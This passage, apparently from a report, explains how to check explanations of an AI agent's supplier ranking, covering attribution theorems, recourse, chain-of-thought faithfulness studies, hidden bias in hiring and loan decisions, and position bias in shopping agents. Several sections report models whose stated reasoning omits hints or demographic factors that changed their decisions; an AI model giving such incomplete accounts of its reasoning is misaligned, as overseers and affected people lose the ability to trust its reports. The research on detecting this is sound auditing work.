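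*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) shows that the problem is general. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would receive if it were the model's only feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the input.

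The user in the theorem sees only the attribution and has to infer how the model behaves near one input, for example whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The researchers judge any rule for making this inference by its sensitivity and specificity, which are its worst-case rates of success on the two kinds of model. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to recognise at least 90% of the models that fall therefore cannot be guaranteed to recognise more than 10% of those that rise. Answering "falls" 90% of the time without looking at the attribution would do just as well.

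The proof relies on completeness, which ties the attribution to the model's behaviour on baseline cases, and these can be far from the input in question. Changing the model's behaviour on those cases can produce any attribution without changing its behaviour near the input. The same attribution of +0.2 can therefore come from a model that scores an option higher when its price falls or from one that scores it lower.

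This is a worst-case result, and it applies only to models flexible enough to allow such adjustments. These include ordinary neural networks but not weighted sums, such as the manufacturer's original formula. The theorem also doesn't establish whether attributions usually work on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tables, perhaps because those models were fairly simple, but no method did well on images.

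The split of A's lead into +0.16 and −0.14 is still correct, but it is a mistake to read it as a forecast of what would happen if B changed its bid.

### Equally accurate models, different winners

So far the model has been fixed. But training can produce several models that perform equally well and treat individual cases differently, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) discuss under the name model multiplicity. The manufacturer might train two models on its past purchases, and both might reproduce those purchases equally well. One multiplies price by reliability and puts A first by 0.02. The other uses

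score = 0.45 × price + 0.55 × reliability

and gives B 0.765 and A 0.745. In the second model, price contributes +0.09 to A's side of the comparison and reliability −0.11. Each attribution is accurate for its own model. If the company used the first one, a full answer to B would include the fact that an equally accurate model would have given it the contract.

Retraining can also change which factor looks most important, even if the top-ranked option stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that this is unavoidable when two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and debt relative to income in a loan application. One training run may rely mainly on the first and the next on the second. An explanation that accurately describes each model must then change between runs, and the ranking can stay stable only if it treats the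 two features as tied. Caraker et al. report unstable orderings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models.

This preprint by three independent researchers should be read with some care. It concerns the order of features, not of options such as suppliers. It also describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Still, the main argument is simple enough to stand on its own. If near-equal models put two features in opposite orders, no single order can match them all.

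A company that rents a language model cannot retrain it 25 times. It could compare models from different providers, but that would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of model, not which model is right. Someone in the company chose the model, and for a contract as close as this one, that choice is one of the causes of the ranking.

### What would have had to be different

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to explain automated decisions without examining or describing the model's inner workings. Their counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the result the person wanted. It doesn't require working out how much each input contributed to the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since taken up the idea in a case about credit scoring.

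With the multiplied score, B needed more than 0.56 to win. A price value above 0.622 or a reliability value above 0.933 would have been enough on its own. B could also have won with smaller improvements in both, such as 0.616 for price and 0.911 for reliability. This combined change is the smallest of the three in straight-line distance, but that measure treats 0.01 of price as equal to 0.01 of reliability. B may be able to cut its price tomorrow but need two years to improve its delivery record.

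Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examined assumptions of this kind, which often go unstated in the advice. One is that a change in the data corresponds to something the person can do, but B's reliability value is a figure in a database that B cannot edit. Another is that the size of a change can be judged from the data alone, without asking how difficult or expensive it would be for this particular supplier. A third is that the change affects nothing else, though a lower price might force B to use cheaper material and then fail more inspections. A fourth is that the model will be the same when B bids again, though a software vendor can change it with an update.

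Companies that give a short list of reasons, as American lenders do when they refuse credit, also assume that the applicant can deal with the reasons one at a time. A 2026 study of language models shows that this assumption can fail badly even when every stated reason is true.

### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The rules bar families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a home suitable to live in, and this family fails on both counts. Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model, received the rules and the application and wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The statement was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will still be refused because it owns a home.

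Each fact is sufficient for the refusal, and neither is necessary. The study tests whether an explanation offers recourse, meaning a change the affected person can make that would alter the decision. An explanation succeeds if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal while the person still asks for the same thing. Telling a supplier that it could have bid for a different contract would not count.

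A reason here is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal, leaving aside what the person is asking for. Citing one complete reason gives recourse exactly when that reason shares a fact with every other reason. Say a purchasing policy rejects suppliers that lack both a quality certificate and a site inspection, and also rejects suppliers that lack both the certificate and insurance. A supplier with none of the three can get past both rules by obtaining the certificate, so citing either reason gives it a change that works. If one rule concerned only the certificate and the other only insurance, neither reason would be enough.

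Arunkumar V applied the condition to seven written rule systems, four for controlling access to computer systems and three for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often real applicants face the problem.

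The study then had 20 language models explain refusals from these systems, and collected 141,750 explanations. On refusals that the benchmark classes as having several reasons, the share offering recourse ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five leading commercial models all reached at least 92%. Success fell as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | The same models, asked to name every rule | 5 leading commercial models |
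|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

A one-sentence instruction to name every rule helped the weaker models a great deal, but an instruction to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models that received it.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the failures. Arunkumar V found that such a check would rate a useful explanation above a useless one 49% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 97% and a weaker judge 67%. An auditor who only confirms that each sentence is true could therefore approve the housing refusal letter.

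Even the successful explanations may not contain usable advice, because the measure accepts any change to the cited facts, including changes the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar V tested this by making the changes that three small models proposed. When the models were told to say what should change, 17% to 21% of their explanations led to an approval. The study also relies on another language model to identify the facts each explanation cites, though its labels matched the author's on 95% of a sample of 200.

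All the decisions came from written rules, so every reason could be computed exactly. A learned ranking has no such rules. Access to them appears to matter, since Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of cases when it could read the rules and in 58% when it could not. For public housing, its success fell from 100% to 15%. When a manager asks a language model to explain another system's ranking, the model is in much the same position as Gemma-4-31B without the rules.

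### When success depends on rivals

Under the housing rules, a family that fixes both problems becomes eligible whatever other families do, but B has to beat A's score.

Suppose the manager tells B that a price value of 0.63 would have won, because B would have scored 0.567 against A's 0.56. B cuts its price accordingly for the next contract. Meanwhile, A has raised its reliability from 0.7 to 0.72 and now scores 0.576, so B loses again despite following accurate advice. If the manager gives C similar advice, and both B and C improve enough to beat A's old score, at most one of them can come first.

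The condition in the recourse study is also harder to meet in a ranking. With fixed rules, B could be sure of success by addressing every reason for its rejection, but in a ranking one of those reasons is A's bid, which B can't change. When the method scores bids relative to one another, improving B's bid can also change its rivals' scores, and so change the score B has to beat. The manager can still tell B what would have won against last month's bids under last month's model. If B might take that as a promise about the next round, the letter should add that the other bids will be new.

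### Settling the question before the calculation

Most of these difficulties shrink if the company decides what it wants to know before it runs anything. It might ask how much price and reliability each contributed to A's lead over B in this model's score, using B's bid as the baseline and averaging over both orders. The only answer is then +0.16 for price and −0.14 for reliability. The calculation takes four runs, two on the real bids (scoring 0.56 and 0.54) and two on mixtures of them (scoring 0.72 and 0.42). An auditor with access to the same model can repeat them. If the purchasing procedure specifies the question, baseline and method in advance, the manager also can't compare +0.16 with +0.11 and choose the number that looks better in the letter.

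The procedure would have to name the model version, the result to explain, the comparator and the inputs to vary. These should include inputs that ought not to matter, such as the order of the bids, because the method cannot attribute the result to an input it never varies. Publishing the procedure would not prove that the company's choices were the best ones, and B could still argue for a different baseline, but B would be able to see which choices produced the number.

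Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their theorem. They advise users to define the task first and then query the model about it directly, many times if necessary. If B wants to know whether a price value of 0.65 would have won, an engineer can enter that price and rerun the comparison instead of inferring the answer from an attribution. If the agent's answers vary from run to run, the engineer would report how often B won.

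Broad questions take many model runs to answer this way. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to check whether a model reacts to any combination of small changes in ten features. They define a reaction as a change of more than 1% in the output when the features move by up to 5%, and they assume that the output can't change faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would then detect a reaction more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For a single feature, their formula passes 90% after five runs under the same assumptions. These figures are only a guide to scale for agents, because one altered word may reverse an agent's choice, and nothing guarantees a limit on how fast its output can change.

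## The reasons an agent gives for its own ranking

A self-explanation is the reasons a language model gives for its own output. It is easier to get than an explanation based on rerunning the model on altered bids, which takes time and someone who can set up the runs. A user can ask the agent in one sentence why it ranked A above B, and the agent will answer in fluent English. The one-page summary that the purchasing manager read before approving the order contains a self-explanation, which may be the only explanation the manager ever sees.

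### Reasons before and after the answer

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. A model produces each token from all the text before it, so the steps can change the answer. For example, if the model has written that option A has the lower delivered cost, that sentence is part of its input when it names the top option.

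The bids are part of the input too, and the model can draw on anything in them whether or not its written steps mention it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds even for tasks that a model could not do without the steps. On other tasks the steps may matter little. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or put mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

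A reason written after the answer can't have affected it. By then the input contains the bids and the words "Supplier A", and the model continues that text with an account of why A won. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model produces this account the same way it produced the answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Some researchers think models have a little of this access, and one experiment described below supports them.

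In either kind of text, a sentence about A's delivery record may accurately describe the part that delivery played in the computation, but someone has to check that by other means. A fuel gauge's needle moves because a float in the tank moves it, and no comparable mechanism makes the sentence match the computation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for reasons can also change the decision. A company that asks for reasons when testing its agent, but not when using it, has tested a different set-up from the one it uses.

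### Planting a known cause

Researchers seldom know what caused a model's answer, so some of them introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check the model's reasoning for any acknowledgement of the hint.

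Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

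A few months earlier, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 are 20 points apart, so the figure depends on the test as well as the model. It also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

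Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, more than a quarter of those that contained a hint. Among these runs, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The average was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. A manager who mentions to the agent that A has always been a good partner gives it this kind of hint.

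In a keyword search, Young found signs that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A keyword search is weak evidence for that, because reasoning that repeats the question could also contain the keywords. The gap still matters to a manager who reads only the agent's summary.

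These rates are rough. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that leading models fall for planted hints less and less often, which leaves researchers with little to measure. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

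### The same résumé under two names

The same method works with details that occur in real applications, not just with artificial hints in exam questions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They varied the names and pronouns on real résumés so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or a White candidate, and from a woman or a man. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

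With little else in the prompt, the models treated the candidates almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details: the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With these additions, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, and the gender differences were generally smaller.

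The differences were hard to predict. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap by race grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta. With the same description, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, but the gaps disappeared when they had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first. The gaps came back when the prompt also demanded a highly selective choice, although the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

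Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but when they deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same size. Removing the names didn't solve the problem either. Open models favoured an anonymous résumé that listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over the same résumé with Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal things other than race.

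The researchers then checked the written reasoning in the conditions where interview rates differed significantly. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer, trained reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

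In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same engineering degree and the same two decades of mostly military IT work. In the reasoning a reviewer would have read, Claude 4 Sonnet listed the military background and résumé format as concerns for both. It concluded that Williams's skills were transferable and recommended an interview, but it rejected Baker, concluding that someone without experience at a modern technology company might not be in the top tier.

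Either note would pass an ordinary review, since it is coherent and discusses only the job. One such pair proves little, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The evidence that race and gender had an effect is that the changes tended in one direction across the whole set of résumés, a pattern nobody could see in a single file.

The test was still simpler than real recruitment because it had no detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders. Companies have also released newer models since then. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for unstated factors. A language model proposes factors that might matter and writes versions of each application with and without them. Software then counts how many decisions flip in each direction. The method reports a factor if the flips lean significantly one way and the reasoning cites the factor in no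 more than 30% of the flipped cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models, using résumés from Karvonen and Marks together with invented loan and university applications. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, usually without citing gender or race. The differences were about 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues regard these as lower bounds because their statistical thresholds were strict, and they note that written reasoning had reduced the gaps in the earlier study too.

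The loan applications revealed factors that an auditor might not think to test. Two of Google's Gemma models had approval rates 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher for formally worded applications than for informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

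Reasoning that does mention such a factor also needs careful interpretation. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, and GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In its reasoning about loans, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The method counts that as a mention, but calling a factor irrelevant doesn't show that it had no effect.

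Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and leave open whether a particular shift is unfair. It might be reasonable to value formal wording in some jobs. None of this research involved suppliers, but bids also differ in tone and quality of English, and a small foreign workshop would have reason to ask whether that lowered its score.

### Asking for the three main reasons

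The hiring studies looked for factors that the reasoning left out. A manager usually asks for something more specific, such as the three things that mattered most. In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY published a test of that request.

The study used 100 invented clients looking for a financial adviser. Each client had 18 features, including age, financial goals and the assets available to invest. Each time, the model received one client and the same 13 advisers. It chose the best match and then listed, in order, the three client features that had influenced it most, picking from a fixed list of names. The study counts eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All ran at temperature zero.

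To measure how necessary a feature was, the researchers changed it to a very different value and ran the model three times. The necessity score is the share of runs in which the model chose a different adviser. To measure sufficiency, they kept the feature, replaced the other 17 with "unknown", and again ran the model three times. The sufficiency score is the share of runs in which it chose the original adviser.

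They then compared the order in which the model had listed its three reasons with the order of the scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. For three items without ties it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 4

where d is the difference between an item's two positions. Suppose the model lists goals, age and assets, but the scores put age first, goals second and assets third. Two items are each one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.5. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and random orders average 0.

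Across the eight models, the average was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency. The stated order was therefore better than a random one, but on average worse than an order with two neighbouring reasons swapped. Necessity scores ranged from 0.153 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.571 for Sonnet 5. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that whether such explanations are faithful depends heavily on the model and the task.

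The choice of reasons was a bigger problem than their order. In 57.6% of responses, at least one feature the model had not listed was more necessary than the weakest of the three it had listed. The figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. The comparison is demanding because it sets the best of 15 unlisted features against the worst of three listed ones. Each score rests on only three runs, so luck probably explains part of the best unlisted feature's score.

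The averages suggest that chance is only part of the explanation. The strongest unlisted feature had a mean necessity score of 0.698, compared with 0.731 for the model's first reason, 0.583 for its second and 0.482 for its third. If a purchasing agent behaved the same way, a letter giving B three reasons could easily leave out one that mattered about as much as the first.

The models did better in aggregate. The features they cited most often across all 100 clients were largely the ones with the highest average scores, with a correlation of 0.903 for necessity and 0.808 for sufficiency. A board member could learn something about what the system generally responds to from a hundred self-explanations, but B has only the one about its own bid.

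More reasoning helped in one respect. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the adviser task. Its second column shows how often the model left out a feature that was more sufficient than one it listed.

| Reasoning effort | Stronger feature left out (sufficiency) | Stated order against necessity | Stated order against sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
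| Medium | 48% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out fewer of the stronger features, but the order of its reasons stopped improving after the first or second step. Pawar and colleagues also prompted models to criticise and revise their explanations or to imagine changing each factor. None of these prompts consistently made the stated order better match how necessary each factor was.

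In a second task, the models rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages from a list of eight types, such as personal data, profanity or a request for illegal advice. The stated reasons matched the factors' actual influence better than in the first task, with correlations of 0.431 for necessity and 0.580 for sufficiency. The models left out a stronger factor in 25.8% of comparisons for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. Part of the improvement comes from the design, since a model that names three of at most four factors can omit only one. Even so, the models most often cited jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the risk score.

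Asking again, whether of the same model or a different one, may not confirm an explanation. When models could name their reasons in their own words, about 93% of the reasons changed wording or position between repeated queries. Much of that was paraphrase, but when models chose from a fixed list of names, nearly a quarter of the reasons still changed on the adviser task. Different models tended to name similar reasons for the same client and to put the shared ones in a similar order. Agreement between two models therefore doesn't confirm their reasons, because both can leave out the same factor.

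The study's clients were invented, and BNY can't release them because they are based on its internal material. The models chose one adviser and didn't rank all 13. When the researchers tried milder replacements on two of the models, the necessity of the first reason fell from 0.573 to 0.412. The researchers didn't test whether the recommended advisers were suitable, or whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them.

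### Predicting decisions from the reasons

Mayne and colleagues take a more favourable view, based on a different test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two employees who differ in one or two details, and had a model decide the first case in each pair and explain its decision. Five other language models then predicted its decision on the second case, with and without the explanation.

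Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. All 18 models in the study, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored between 11% and 37%. Random variation in the models' decisions accounted for only part of the shortfall from 100%. Qwen3-32B scored 36%, but a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 78%.

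The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example). The scores fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions, contrary to the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues. But this advantage is small. In every model family, explanations from a different family still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from any sensible account of why someone would make that decision.

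Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men, so anyone who had relied on its explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

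The benefit also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas like this one to 43% on diagnosing diabetes. Language models made all the predictions, so the results don't show how much a purchasing manager or a supplier would gain from reading the same explanations.

### The dispute over the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues (July 2026) argue that the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and observe whether the output changes. That works if a model responds to similar inputs in similar ways, but language models can change their answer because of a comma, or give different answers to the same prompt. If a tester removes the information that an explanation cites, the model may fill the gap from general knowledge and answer as before, or it may react to the strangeness of the altered text.

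These objections are stronger against BNY's results than against the hiring results. The last objection applies to BNY's sufficiency score because a client with 17 unknown features is unlike any client an adviser would meet. The necessity score is better because it uses valid replacement values, but changing a value also changes the wording. Separating the two effects would require knowing how often the model changes adviser when only the wording changes. In the hiring results, both versions of a résumé are ordinary text with no information missing, and random changes would not repeatedly favour the same group.

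Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make decisions and act on them. They suggest treating the model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, and not as an account of how the model decided. They still require faithfulness, because they think people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it". But if the existing tests can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, their position leaves people with no way to know which explanations they can safely use.

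In the purchasing case, the auditor can use the agent's summary as a list of claims to check. If the summary cites A's quality certificate, the auditor can check whether the certificate is valid. If it cites delivery, the auditor can ask for a rerun with different delivery figures. Pawar and colleagues recommend something similar when they call such explanations testable claims. But the auditor also has to report whether the agent followed the purchasing policy, and can't tell that from good arguments for A. The note on Todd Baker gave a reviewer clear, job-related arguments to weigh, but it drew attention away from the difference that had changed the decision.

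The losing supplier, B, wants to know what to change, so an explanation is useful to B if acting on it would improve its ranking. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a way to measure this for systems that match patients to clinical trials. The system must name the conditions its decision depends on. The researchers then change those conditions and count how often the decision flips.

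The same paper describes a system, VERDICT, that is built to pass this test. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. A separate program, called a solver, makes the decision and calculates the smallest change that would reverse it. The language model then only puts the result into words. Given the logical statements, the stated change always reverses the decision, but the language model can still make mistakes in the translation. The system also needs written requirements, which clinical trials have. A manufacturer that asks an agent for its judgement of three bids has no equivalent.

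For such a ranking, an engineer would have to make the change that the agent's explanation implies, such as lowering B's price, and run the comparison again. This is the kind of necessity test that Herrewijnen and colleagues consider unreliable for language models. Judging the explanation by its usefulness to B therefore has the same problem.

An explanation can also pass this test and still be unfaithful. Suppose the agent that always picked the first bid on a list sorted by price tells B that B lost on price. If B bids lowest next time, its bid will move to the top of the list and win, so the advice was good. But an auditor who accepted the same explanation would wrongly conclude that the agent compares prices, when it actually picks whichever bid is listed first.

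## Checking an explanation: records, repeated runs, controlled changes and inspection of the model

An auditor could shuffle the bids and run the agent again to check whether it always picks the first one. This requires the original bids, the agent's instructions and the same version of the model. If nobody kept them, the auditor has only the agent's statement that bid B lost on price.

### What to keep

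Most business software keeps an audit trail of who did what, when, and whether someone approved it. For the order to Supplier A, the trail might show that the agent ran a search at 9:02, drafted an order at 9:06 and received the manager's approval at 9:31. Even if all of this were accurate, the auditor wouldn't know which suppliers the search returned or what was on the manager's screen.

TechTarget calls the fuller account a decision trail. It adds the evidence available at the time, what the AI system did with that evidence, what the reviewer saw and then accepted or changed, which policy applied, and who owned the decision. This is practical advice from a trade publication, not a research result, and its checklist doesn't mention the model version, which a rerun needs. For the machined part, a decision record might look like this:

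| What the manufacturer stores | What someone can check with it later |
|---|---|
| The manager's instruction and the requirements the agent drew from it | Whether the agent added a requirement, such as a certificate |
| The search queries and every supplier they returned | Whether a supplier dropped out before the comparison |
| The complete final prompt, with the bids in their original order | Whether another order produces another winner |
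| The model version and settings | Whether a rerun tests the same system |
| The agent's full output and the summary on the manager's screen | What the summary left out |
| The manager's edits, questions and approval, and the policy in force that day | Who decided, and under which rules |

The record should also identify the source of each fact. As TechTarget points out, an account can look active in one system while another shows a compliance block or regional restriction on it. If the agent read only the first system, its ranking may follow correctly from incomplete data.

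A good record can fully explain a step that ordinary software carries out. If a filter removed a fourth supplier because the database listed no certificate, the log and the filter's code explain the removal. But when the model compared A and B, the record contains only its input and output, and neither includes the reason it ranked A above B.

The record of the manager's part has a similar gap. It can show that the summary appeared on the screen, and perhaps that the manager had B's bid open for forty seconds, but not that the manager relied on either. A note in which the manager lists what they checked is useful, but it is another self-report.

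### Shuffling the bids

An engineer who has the final prompt on file can rerun the comparison with the bids in another order. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, did this on a large scale with shopping agents. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked the agent to pick one for a typical customer. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and the placement of labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

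Because chance decided where each product and label went, any consistent effect of position or label must come from the position or label itself. Allouah and colleagues estimated these effects with a standard model of choice. Each product j gets a total U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, and

P(the agent picks j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's total and the second column adds 0.557. The bottom-right corner adds 0. A product in the second place of the top row is therefore about 5.9 times (exp(1.781)) as likely to win as an identical product in the bottom-right corner. The next table applies the published estimates to eight identical products. If position had no effect, each would win 12.5% of the time.

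| Model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

An "Overall Pick" label also raised a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

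Allouah and colleagues also tested the models on a plain ranked list of product data with no images, which is closer to the supplier case because a purchasing agent usually reads text rather than a picture of a shop page. Position still had strong effects. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. An instruction to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. In the shop-page version, the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. A company's test results from the preview would have been wrong after the update, which is a good reason to store the model version.

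*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) found a preference for the first option under a different design, in which models saw two matched products and had to answer "Left" or "Right". GPT-4o chose the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little distinguished the two products. The small Llama-3.1-8B chose the first about 97% of the time. These models are older, as are those in the 2025 study, so the numbers don't show how strongly a leading model of autumn 2026 would react, and a company has to measure its own agent.

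Three suppliers can appear in six orders. Say the manufacturer runs each order 20 times, 120 runs in all, and gets these invented results:

| Order in the prompt | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 10 | 1 |

A wins 71 of the 120 runs, or 59%. It wins 48 of the 60 runs in which its bid comes first, but only 23 of the 60 in which B's comes first. A's bid came first in the original prompt. The agent therefore slightly favours A on average, but B would probably have won if the software had listed B's bid first.

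The number of runs limits how much anyone can read into such a table. If the agent picks A in a share p of n runs, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If an agent ranks option A first in 60% of repeated runs, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way with 20 runs and 9 points with 120. A company that reruns a ranking five times and gets A first in four of them has learned very little about how often the agent ranks A first.

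An even split also does not prove that the agent rates two bids equally. Buecheler and colleagues note that an agent that always picks the first product listed would still choose each product 50% of the time once the order is balanced. The report therefore has to give the results for each order along with the average. Running the agent 120 times on one contract provides evidence about that contract only. Buecheler and colleagues make the same point about their own study, which had 113,472 trials but only six pairs of products in each of two categories.

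### Changing one factor and leaving the rest

Reordering the bids can rule position in or out as a cause, but B also wants to know whether price decided the result. To test this, an engineer changes only A's price and reruns the comparison, balancing the order of the bids each time.

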